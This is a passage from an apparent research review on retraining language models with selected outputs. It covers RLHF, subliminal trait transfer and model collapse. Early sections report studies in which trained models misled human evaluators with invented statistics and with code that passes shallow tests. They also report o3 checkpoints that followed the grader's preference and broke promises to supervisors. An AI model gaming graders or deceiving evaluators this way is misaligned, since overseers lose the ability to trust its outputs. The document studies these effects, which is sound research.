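Readers can spot flattery if they look for it, but the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues concerned errors that people looked for and missed. It showed with human evaluators that ordinary RLHF could raise approval without raising correctness. The models it used are now very old, and its importance is mainly historical.

One task was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other was to write a program. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models with RLHF, then had people judge answers to 250 problems per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes. They earned more for correct judgements.

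The table shows three training set-ups. Two were for the reading task, one using a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other using one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The third, for programming, rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| | Reading, similar arguments | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
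|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of them. After training on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

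The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the flaws that people look for. On the reading task, the original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong option and supported it with invented statistics or selected quotations. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easy to spot.

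Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, or slightly more. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for actually being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

The three-minute limit made the problem worse, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in that time and evaluators had to rely partly on the model's account of the passage. People with more time, or with tools to check quotations and run thorough tests, would probably have caught more errors. But anyone who judges thousands of candidates is also short of time, and the most convincing mistakes are the most likely to end up in the chosen outputs.

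### Learning to side with the grader

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training rewarded convincing answers whether or not the model knew anything about the evaluators. A more capable model might form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

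When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's good behaviour doesn't show which of them it is following. So the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

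Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. Its seemingly honest 9% depended on a belief about what would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader over users or leadership when they conflicted. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

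The researchers also report that a late version gave an even number when it was asked for an odd one and shown a data block indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. They picked this example because it was striking and don't present it as typical.

An automated program scored the code in these experiments, and none of the versions tested was the model that OpenAI released. The study therefore doesn't show that models trained on people's choices learn to please the choosers in this sense, but it shows why a chooser's approval would be weak evidence about such a model. Whenever the chooser can tell good from bad, a model that optimizes for approval would write the same text as one that optimizes for helpfulness.

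### Traits that no reader can detect

A careful evaluator with unlimited time could catch a false quotation or a broken promise, but a model can also pass on traits that can't be found by reading its outputs. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A teacher model passes a trait to a student model through text unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual design:

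1. Give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student, a copy of the same original model without the cat prompt, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, and one replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In experiments by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the researchers trained and tested it with Qwen's default system prompt, and up to 97.9% when they used a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher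 wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new kinds of task tested.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let both models start with the same weights, and let d be the small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about J × d, where J is a table of how much each part of the output responds to each weight. A student that adjusts its weights to reproduce that output moves them in the direction Jᵀ × J × d, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

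d · (Jᵀ × J × d) = |J × d|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whatever the prompt was about. The argument doesn't involve owls or cats, so removing every mention of them from the text doesn't affect it.

The argument depends on both models sharing the table J. If the student started from different weights, the adjustment that reproduces the teacher's numbers would have no particular connection with the one that gave the teacher its preference for cats. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a trait likewise passed between two models only if they shared a starting point or behaved very similarly. The condition may be looser for prose. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures.

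The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also covers only a single small step of imitation, whereas real training takes many steps on sampled and filtered text.

#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition is called its rank. With Qwen's default system prompt, the preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and almost absent at ranks 4 and 512. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

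The effect also depended on the student seeing familiar instructions. At rank 32, removing the default prompt during testing cut the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

A model may still have a trait that no longer shows in its answers. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the original model, on numbers generated by the model before it. With the usual system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teacher to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth student never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction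 on every question. They picked two of their three chains because most of those teachers' outputs passed the filter, so these rates may be higher than usual.

#### What this means for harmless-looking chosen text

When a model trains on its own chosen outputs, the teacher and student are the same model, so they share a starting point. If the current version keeps training on what it has just written, the student already has whatever traits the teacher has, so the text adds no new ones. The more likely effect is that unwanted habits persist when developers expected the new data to remove them.

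The risk is greater when developers return to the original model in each round and train it on outputs that a later version wrote. Suppose the later version has become sycophantic, and choosers pick its best computer programs. Even if the programs are flawless and contain no flattery, the new model might still become somewhat sycophantic. None of the experiments described here tested this with outputs that people had chosen. They used filters based on rules about format and content, but a human reader faces the same difficulty because nothing in the text reveals the sycophancy.

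A human chooser shares no weights with the model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the person's unrelated tastes to reach the model through their choices. But *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI judge's hidden trait can reach a student that trains only on its own outputs, scored by that judge.

Chosen text passes on a trait only if the teacher has that trait and the training method and instructions suit transmission, so it would be wrong to conclude that such text is generally contaminated. But in the experiments, models picked up traits from data that looked clean to readers, so developers also have to test the model's behaviour.

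*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses a simple control that would suit a selection loop. It trains a second student in the same way on text from the original model, which lacks the trait, so any difference between the two students comes from the teacher. The tests should cover more than the trait developers suspect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead. The tests should also include the system prompt used in training, because the tenth generation of owl-loving models would have passed without it.

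## Repeated retraining without human selection

A model can change over many rounds of retraining even if nobody selects among its outputs. Each version learns from a random sample of the previous version's text, which never matches that version exactly, and the errors accumulate. Some of the narrowing and drift that occurs when people select the outputs would therefore happen anyway, so retraining without selection provides a baseline for judging the effect of their choices.

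### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest version of the problem replaces the language model with a bell curve, which has only a centre and a variance (a measure of its spread). The loop works like this:

1. Draw 100 numbers at random from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve, using the numbers' average as its centre and their average squared distance from that centre as its variance.
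3. Discard the numbers and repeat with the new curve.

Step 2 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because a set of numbers lies closer to its own average than to the true centre. With n numbers per round,

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 numbers in each round, the expected variance falls by 1% every time and reaches about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds, so the curve becomes too narrow. By then its centre has also drifted, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

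Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but the variance still shrinks to zero if the retraining loop runs forever. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof of this. The average variance over many runs stays level only because a few runs end up with an enormous variance.

Text loses its rare cases in a similar way, because a rare reply may not appear in the sample. If the next model only reproduced the frequencies in its training set, that reply could never return, but a real language model would still give it a tiny probability. Larger samples also slow the loss. With 10,000 numbers per round, the bell curve would keep 99% of its variance on average after 100 rounds.

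### Replacing old data or keeping it

In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues tested this kind of loop on a language model in *The Curse of Recursion*, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2024. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on text from its own previous version. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later versions also wrote text that the original model would never have produced. The model is tiny by current standards, and the experiment now matters mainly because it brought the problem to wide attention.

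In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier studies had largely assumed that each round's data replaced the previous round's. They trained a series of small language models, the first on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each later model trained either only on new stories generated by the previous model or on those stories plus all the earlier data.

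When new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. By the eighth round, a model with 125 million parameters was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones, the error stayed level or fell. Having more data explained only part of this benefit, because models trained on an equally large set of only new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

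GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from language models. Keeping the original data helped because it stayed fixed while the models changed, not because people wrote it.

Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples per round.

#### Why keeping the data works

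In the bell-curve loop, suppose that each new batch joins the earlier ones instead of replacing them. The second batch is then half of the data, the third is a third, and the hundredth is only 1%. A sampling error in batch k shifts the result by 1/k as much as it would alone, so its squared effect is divided by k². As a share of the original variance, the expected squared drift of the centre adds up to roughly

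(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64/n

This sum stays finite however long the loop runs. For a single-variable bell curve, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the share of the variance that survives in the long run is, on average,

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Suppose a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to numbers drawn from its previous fit, with 100 new numbers per round. If each batch is added to the earlier ones, on average about 98% of the original variance remains in the long run. If each batch replaces the last, on average 37% remains after 100 rounds, and the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

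#### What keeping the data costs

The training set grows every round, so each round takes more compute. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tried training each model on a fixed-size random sample of all the data collected so far. The results fell between those of the other two methods. The error usually levelled off, but at a higher value than when the models trained on all the data.

Keeping the data doesn't always preserve detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly from round to round. The pictures continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

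A model can also be stable but worse than one trained only on real data. Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of model-written data could help when real data were scarce, but any amount did harm when real data were plentiful.

Another option is to add fresh real data every round. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data eventually fails, and that a constant share works better for the same total amount. This seems to contradict the bell-curve result, since the real share also approaches zero when data accumulate. The likely explanation is that each new batch has less influence as the accumulated dataset grows.

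### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight meanings of the term:

1. The model's error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. The error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. The error grows without limit as the rounds continue.
4. The variety of outputs shrinks towards zero.
5. Extra training data improve the model less than real data would.
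6. Whole categories of output disappear or blend together.
7. Rare cases disappear.
8. The model produces things that never occur in the real data.

A single experiment can count as collapse in one sense and not in another. OPT-125M's error levelled off, so Schaeffer and colleagues say it did not collapse in the third, sixth or seventh sense. It did collapse in the eighth sense, because later versions wrote text the original never would have. In another experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping the data prevents collapse.

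Whether the bell-curve loop collapses in the third sense depends on whether the fit divides by n or n − 1 when estimating the variance. A standard measure of the error adds the squared shift in the centre to the squared change in the standard deviation. If the fit divides by n, the expected error never exceeds twice the original variance, so the loop doesn't collapse in this sense. If it divides by n − 1, the expected error grows without limit. In both cases the variance eventually shrinks towards zero, which is collapse in the fourth sense.

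#### Which assumptions match practice

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results rest on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers discard all earlier data. In practice, earlier data remains available after a model is trained, and training sets have been getting larger and cleaner. They therefore consider a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare material and call for more research on how much.

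Some researchers are more worried. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Xie and Hu's claim is about repeated training without real data, which Schaeffer and colleagues agree is harmful. The result from Dohmatob and colleagues is closest to the fifth sense of collapse, and a model can stop improving without getting worse.

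The case for optimism is about pretraining on text from the web. It applies less directly to a selection loop, because developers decide what each version trains on and could easily drop the old data and use only the latest outputs.

Models may also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat this as a network in which each arrow leads from a source of data to a model that learns from it. They define collapse as an error much larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as human text or a model that no longer changes. A model with one stable source still collapses if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own outputs.

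### When a machine does the choosing

Developers can have a program or another model filter the outputs, which is much cheaper than paying people. Like a human choice, a filter changes how common each text is:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of acceptance

If a checker accepts correct texts with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b, training on the accepted texts multiplies the odds of a correct text by a/b. For example, if it accepts 90% of correct texts and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that is right half the time would be right 75% of the time after one round and 90% after two. If a and b are equal, the checker only reduces the number of texts.

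A checker helps only if its decisions contain information about quality that the model's samples don't reflect. This information can come from running a program, comparing an answer with a known solution, or asking a stronger model.

#### Mistakes that the checker shares

A checker can be right most of the time and still make things worse in the long run. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain an obvious mistake and 10% contain a mistake that the checker also believes. It accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the obvious mistakes and 95% of the shared ones. If each new model exactly reproduces the accepted answers, the shares change as follows:

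| Round | Correct | Obvious mistake | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 10 | 52% | 0% | 48% |

The first two rounds look successful because the obvious mistakes disappear, but the shared mistake then gradually replaces correct answers. A developer who tested the checker only in the first round would have found that it worked well.

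A model is especially likely to repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work, but self-checking can sometimes help. A model that solves an equation wrongly may catch the error by substituting its answer back in, because the extra calculation gives it new information. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that such checks can stand in for scarce real data.

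#### Checkers with a narrow reference

The best-known argument for checking generated texts before training on them comes from *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper measured how closely generated texts matched correct reference texts, for example by counting shared words, and kept the closest matches. This kind of selection can prevent collapse, but it relies on references that cover everything the model should be able to write.

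Qiao and colleagues studied retraining on synthetic data when the checker may reject accurate examples. For example, a hospital that can't share patient records might check synthetic records against its own patients and reject accurate records of conditions it rarely sees. They proved that if a checker always favours outputs near one ideal, repeated retraining shrinks the variance of a bell curve to zero, even when all earlier data remain in the training set. The proof doesn't depend on why the checker favours that ideal, so a person's taste could have the same effect.

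If each round adds only the half of the new numbers closest to the centre, the added numbers have about 14% of the current curve's variance. After 100 rounds with all earlier data kept, the curve would have about 2% of its original variance, compared with about 98% without selection. Keeping old data therefore protects against random sampling error but not against a consistent bias in the data added.

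### Code models that review their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared outside checks with self-review in four small programming models. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. They tried five filters:

- **No review:** keep everything.
- **Compilation:** keep programs that Python can compile.
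- **Fixed rules:** keep programs that are long enough and not too repetitive.
- **Probability:** keep the quarter that the model itself considers most probable.
- **Self-scoring:** keep the quarter that the model itself scores highest.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks. For each model, it gives the better score from the two outside checks and the better score from the two kinds of self-review.

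| Model | Before retraining | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse regardless of the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs verification from outside the model, but self-review had the best final score for three of the four models. On a second test, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review. Small differences mean little because scores varied a lot between rounds. SantaCoder with self-scoring, for example, solved 6.1% of the HumanEval+ problems after the fourth round and 10.4% after the fifth.

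The outside checks probably failed because they gave so little information about whether a program was correct. A program can compile and still solve the wrong problem, and none of the filters tested whether it did what the task asked. In the final round with Qwen, 90% of the programs that passed the compilation check ran, compared with 33% with no review, but the model still lost almost three-quarters of its original score. Self-review didn't even remove broken programs, since only 32% of those it accepted ran.

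Each round also used only the new programs for training, which is the setup that does the most damage when there is no filter. Adding 5% fresh, verified code to them didn't help. A fairer test of outside verification would run each program against tests for its task and keep the earlier data.

### Correct answers to a narrow range of questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five small language models wrote new practice questions, and GPT-5 mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, verified and corrected the answers. In each of five rounds, the researchers went back to the original model and trained it on the human-made questions plus all the machine-made ones so far.

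They then tested the models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table averages the scores of all five models on four tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, original models | 55.5 |
| Human-made questions only | 56.6 |
| Human-made, plus questions from two plain methods | 55.9 |
| Human-made, plus questions from the researchers' method | 57.4 |

With the plain methods, the models only imitated example questions. Models trained with the extra questions improved, but less than they would have with the human-made questions alone. This is collapse in the second of the eight senses, even though a strong checker had verified the answers.

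The checker controlled the answers but not the subjects of the questions. Luo and colleagues examined one Llama model trained on school mathematics and found that it had improved at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, but got worse at some of its weak subjects, including algebra. These skill profiles are approximate because a language model sorted the questions by skill and no expert checked its labels.

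In their own method, the researchers ask the model for questions about its weak skills, sample several answers to each question, and keep the questions on which the answers disagree moderately. If all the answers agree, the question is probably too easy or the model is confidently wrong, and if they disagree wildly, the question is probably too hard. When the method did not target weak skills, one Llama model's average score was 43.2 instead of 45.2, slightly below where it had started.

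One model kept improving through nine rounds, though by less each time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 mini supplied new knowledge in every round. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep learning from its own questions when a stronger model answers them, but not that it can improve alone.

### Models that prefer their own output

A stronger judge may still be biased towards text like its own. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

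In a loop that mixes human and machine text, this bias could remove the human text that keeps the model stable. If people wrote 10% of the candidate texts, and an AI judge accepted 60% of the machine-written texts but only 30% of the human ones, the human share of the next training set would fall to about 5%. If the same judge also scored the finished model, this drop might look like an improvement. Developers can prevent the drop by reserving a fixed share of each training set for human text, regardless of the judge's scores.

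## Repeated retraining with human selection

Suppose a model writes half its summaries in the first person and half in the third. People shown one of each prefer the first person 60% of the time. In every round, the model writes random pairs of summaries, people pick a winner from each pair, and the next model trains only on the winners and exactly reproduces their mix of first and third person.

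Let p be the share of first-person summaries. Both summaries in a pair are in the first person with probability p², and a pair contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). Among the winners,

new share = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The share of the preferred kind rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty, although the choosers' preference never exceeds 60:40. The preferred kind becomes dominant because each round starts from a model that already reflects all the earlier choices. Its share changes fastest when the two kinds are about equally common, because more pairs then contain both kinds, and choosers can only favour one kind in those pairs.

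Now let half of each round's training data come from the original, evenly split mix. The share settles where the pull of the choices balances the pull of the original data, at about 55%, and further rounds don't move it. With less original data, it settles higher:

| Original data in each round | Long-run share of the preferred kind |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 98% |
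| None | 100% |

### The general result

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of texts and candidates. In their model, each text x has a fixed reward r(x), choosers pick one of K candidates according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the new model matches the winners exactly. Then

new probability of x = old probability of x × H(x)

where H(x) is the average, over the random rivals that x might meet, of

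K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(reward) for the K − 1 rivals)

In the example, K is 2. A first-person summary is paired with another first-person summary with probability p, which gives a factor of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Otherwise, it is paired with a summary of the other kind, which gives a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The average factor is 1 + 0.2(1 − p), and multiplying it by p gives the new share of first-person summaries.

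H(x) can't exceed K, the number of candidates, so having few candidates limits how much one round can change the outputs. Starting from an even split, one round raises the share of preferred outputs to 55% with two candidates and 57.5% with four. The share approaches 60% as the number of candidates grows.

#### Why rewards rise and stop varying

The proof follows the average of exp(r) instead of the average reward itself. In the example, exp(r) can be 1.5 for the preferred kind and 1 for the other, since 1.5/2.5 is 60%. Ferbach and colleagues showed that each round raises this average by at least

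(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / (highest value of exp(r))

Selection can raise the average reward only if the candidates differ in reward, so the gain depends on the variance in reward. In the first round of the example, the average rises by 0.025, from 1.25 to 1.275, while the formula guarantees a gain of at least about 0.021. Once the preferred kind has a 90% share, the variance and the gain are both about a third of their original size.

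The average can never exceed the highest reward, so the total gain over all rounds is limited. This is possible only if the variance shrinks to zero. In the long run, every text the model writes has the highest reward that the original model could reach.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that texts tied for the top reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. If 2% of a model's summaries originally tied for best and a third of those named the cat, a third of the final summaries would name the cat too. This holds only if the tie is exact. Even a 51:49 preference would eventually eliminate the less preferred text, although it would take about 100 rounds to have the effect that a 60:40 preference has in ten.

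#### Rounds as a weakening penalty

As the number of candidates grows, H(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by its current average. So t rounds multiply each text's original probability by exp(t × r(x)), apart from a normalizing constant. The ideal result of RLHF has the same form, with 1/β in place of t, so ten rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty β of 0.1.

With unlimited candidates, each round in the example multiplies the odds of the preferred kind by 1.5. Ten rounds raise the odds to about 58 to 1, a share of 98%. With pairs of candidates, ten rounds raise the share to only 89%, about the same as five rounds with unlimited candidates.

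In RLHF, developers choose how strongly to penalize a model for departing from the original model. When a company keeps retraining a model on its users' choices, the effect is like weakening that penalty with every release, even if nobody decided to. The equivalence is exact only if the rewards stay the same from round to round.

### How much original data the proofs require

When chosen outputs make up a share s of each round's data and the original mix supplies the rest, the update becomes

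new probability = (1 − s) × original probability + s × old probability × H(x)

Because H(x) is at most K, this limits how common any text can become. If no text has yet exceeded M times its original probability, the next round can raise that multiple to at most (1 − s) + sKM. The multiple therefore never exceeds

(1 − s)/(1 − Ks)

as long as s is below 1/K. The KL divergence from the original mix is at most the logarithm of this number. With pairs and a quarter of the data chosen, no text can become more than 1.5 times as common as it was, and the divergence stays below 0.41 nats. With four candidates and a fifth of the data chosen, the limits are four times and 1.39 nats. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) also stays above its original level, so the loop keeps some of its improvement.

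The condition is demanding because more than three-quarters of the data must be original with four candidates, and more than about 94% with sixteen. The example with pairs and half original data is exactly at the limit, where the bound becomes infinite, yet the share of first-person summaries settled at 55%. Even if choosers always picked the first-person summary, the share would settle at only 71%.

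The proof stops at that point because of rare texts. If a text starts with a share a and wins every pair against a different text, its share in the half-original loop settles at √a. A text that began as one in 10,000 would end up as one in 100, a hundredfold increase. Rarer texts would increase by even more, so no single multiple limits the increase for every text.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to choosers who differ from one another and aren't always consistent. The threshold is the same. If original data make up more than (K − 1)/K of each round, the loop converges to the same mix from any starting point, and a small change in the rewards changes that mix only slightly.

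Without original data, the loop still converges, but a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the outcome. If two texts tie for the highest reward, the final model can produce both, but if one has a slightly higher reward, the model ends up producing only that one. A company that ran the loop twice, with slightly different groups of people choosing, could end up with very different models.

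Under extra assumptions, Zhao and colleagues also proved that a loop with original data converges when the number of candidates is unlimited. The 1/K threshold would be zero in that case, so it is a limit of one proof method, and loops that exceed it don't necessarily fail.

### Experiments with images

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of these images. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the researchers retrained the generator. The simulated chooser used scores from an image classifier that was right about 92% of the time.

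When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, planes came to dominate the generated images. Falahati and colleagues used the same set-up with a single favoured class and measured the remaining variety by its entropy, which ended at 0.03 nats, compared with 2.30 nats when ten classes are equally common.

Another run rewarded images that the classifier was confident about, whichever class they belonged to. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. People could introduce the same bias by preferring clear answers, if answers on familiar subjects tend to seem clearer.

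Ferbach and colleagues then repeated the confidence run with real pictures making up two-thirds of each round's data. The classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images suggests 20 candidates per choice, and with that many the theorem would apply only if chosen images made up less than 5% of each round's data. The loop was therefore stable well outside the range the proof covers.

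These experiments used a classifier instead of people to choose outputs, so they don't show the effects of boredom or changing standards. Ten classes of picture are also much easier to count than the valid ways of answering a question. Each graph shows a single run, but three repeat runs gave similar results.

#### The cost of protecting rare kinds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* describes a similar loop that ran for 20 rounds. When the simulated chooser initially preferred planes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95%, and cats became dominant instead when it initially preferred cats. When 90% of each round's data came from CIFAR-10, the classes stayed roughly equal in both cases.

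Original data can be expensive, especially for rare subjects, so the paper gives an algorithm for choosing which original data to add. In a test, the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each while the chooser favoured planes. The researchers set the cost of a picture at 25 to 30 units for those four classes and 1 unit for planes and cars.

| Original data | Share of each round | Cost per round | Least common protected class after 20 rounds |
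|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Mix chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The algorithm's mix met the target and cost a third less than the 80% mix. It saves money by buying mainly what selection would otherwise remove. For a target with four protected classes, the cheapest solution needs original pictures from at most five of the ten classes. But the developers have to list what to protect in advance, and anything valuable they leave out could still disappear.

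These experiments are a better practical guide than the paper's theorem. The theorem guarantees a single stable outcome if the share of chosen images is small enough. With the experiment's settings, that means less than one in ten billion, but the loop worked well with one in ten.

### Why keeping the old data isn't enough

As Qiao and colleagues proved for a bell curve, keeping all the earlier data doesn't protect variety against a selector that always favours outputs near one ideal. A simple case shows why. Let the curve's centre already be at the ideal, and let each new batch have a fraction c of the current variance. Adding a batch to a pool of t equally large batches changes the pool's variance V to

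V × (1 − (1 − c)/(t + 1))

When the old data is kept, each batch has less effect than the one before, but the variance still falls toward zero because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/t raised to the power 1 − c. If the selector keeps the closest half of the new numbers, c is about 0.14, and 2% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and 0.3% after 1,000. If each batch replaced the previous one, the variance would fall to 0.3% in three rounds.

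Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with other distributions, including some with several clusters and one with many extreme values. After 200 rounds with all the data kept, the spread was 95% to 104% of its original size without selection and 1% to 14% with selection. In a distribution with clusters of unequal size, selection also made the smallest cluster less common.

Qiao and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-2-7B, repeatedly on English news summaries. An automatic filter kept the model's summaries that shared the most words with reference summaries of technology stories. On other subjects, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly selected summaries. The gap appeared early and persisted. They designed this as a narrow test of the effect rather than a broad evaluation, and the selection again involved no people.

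#### How this fits with Ferbach's result

Ferbach and colleagues proved that original data can keep the loop stable, while Qiao and colleagues proved that variety disappears even if the original data are kept. The results differ because of the original data's share of the training data. Ferbach's loop mixes in the same share of original data every round. When data accumulate in equal batches, the original batch falls from half of the pool after one round to 9% after ten and 1% after 100.

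The 60:40 example gives different results under the three policies:

| Rounds | Latest choices only | All earlier data kept | Half original data every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 79% | 55% |

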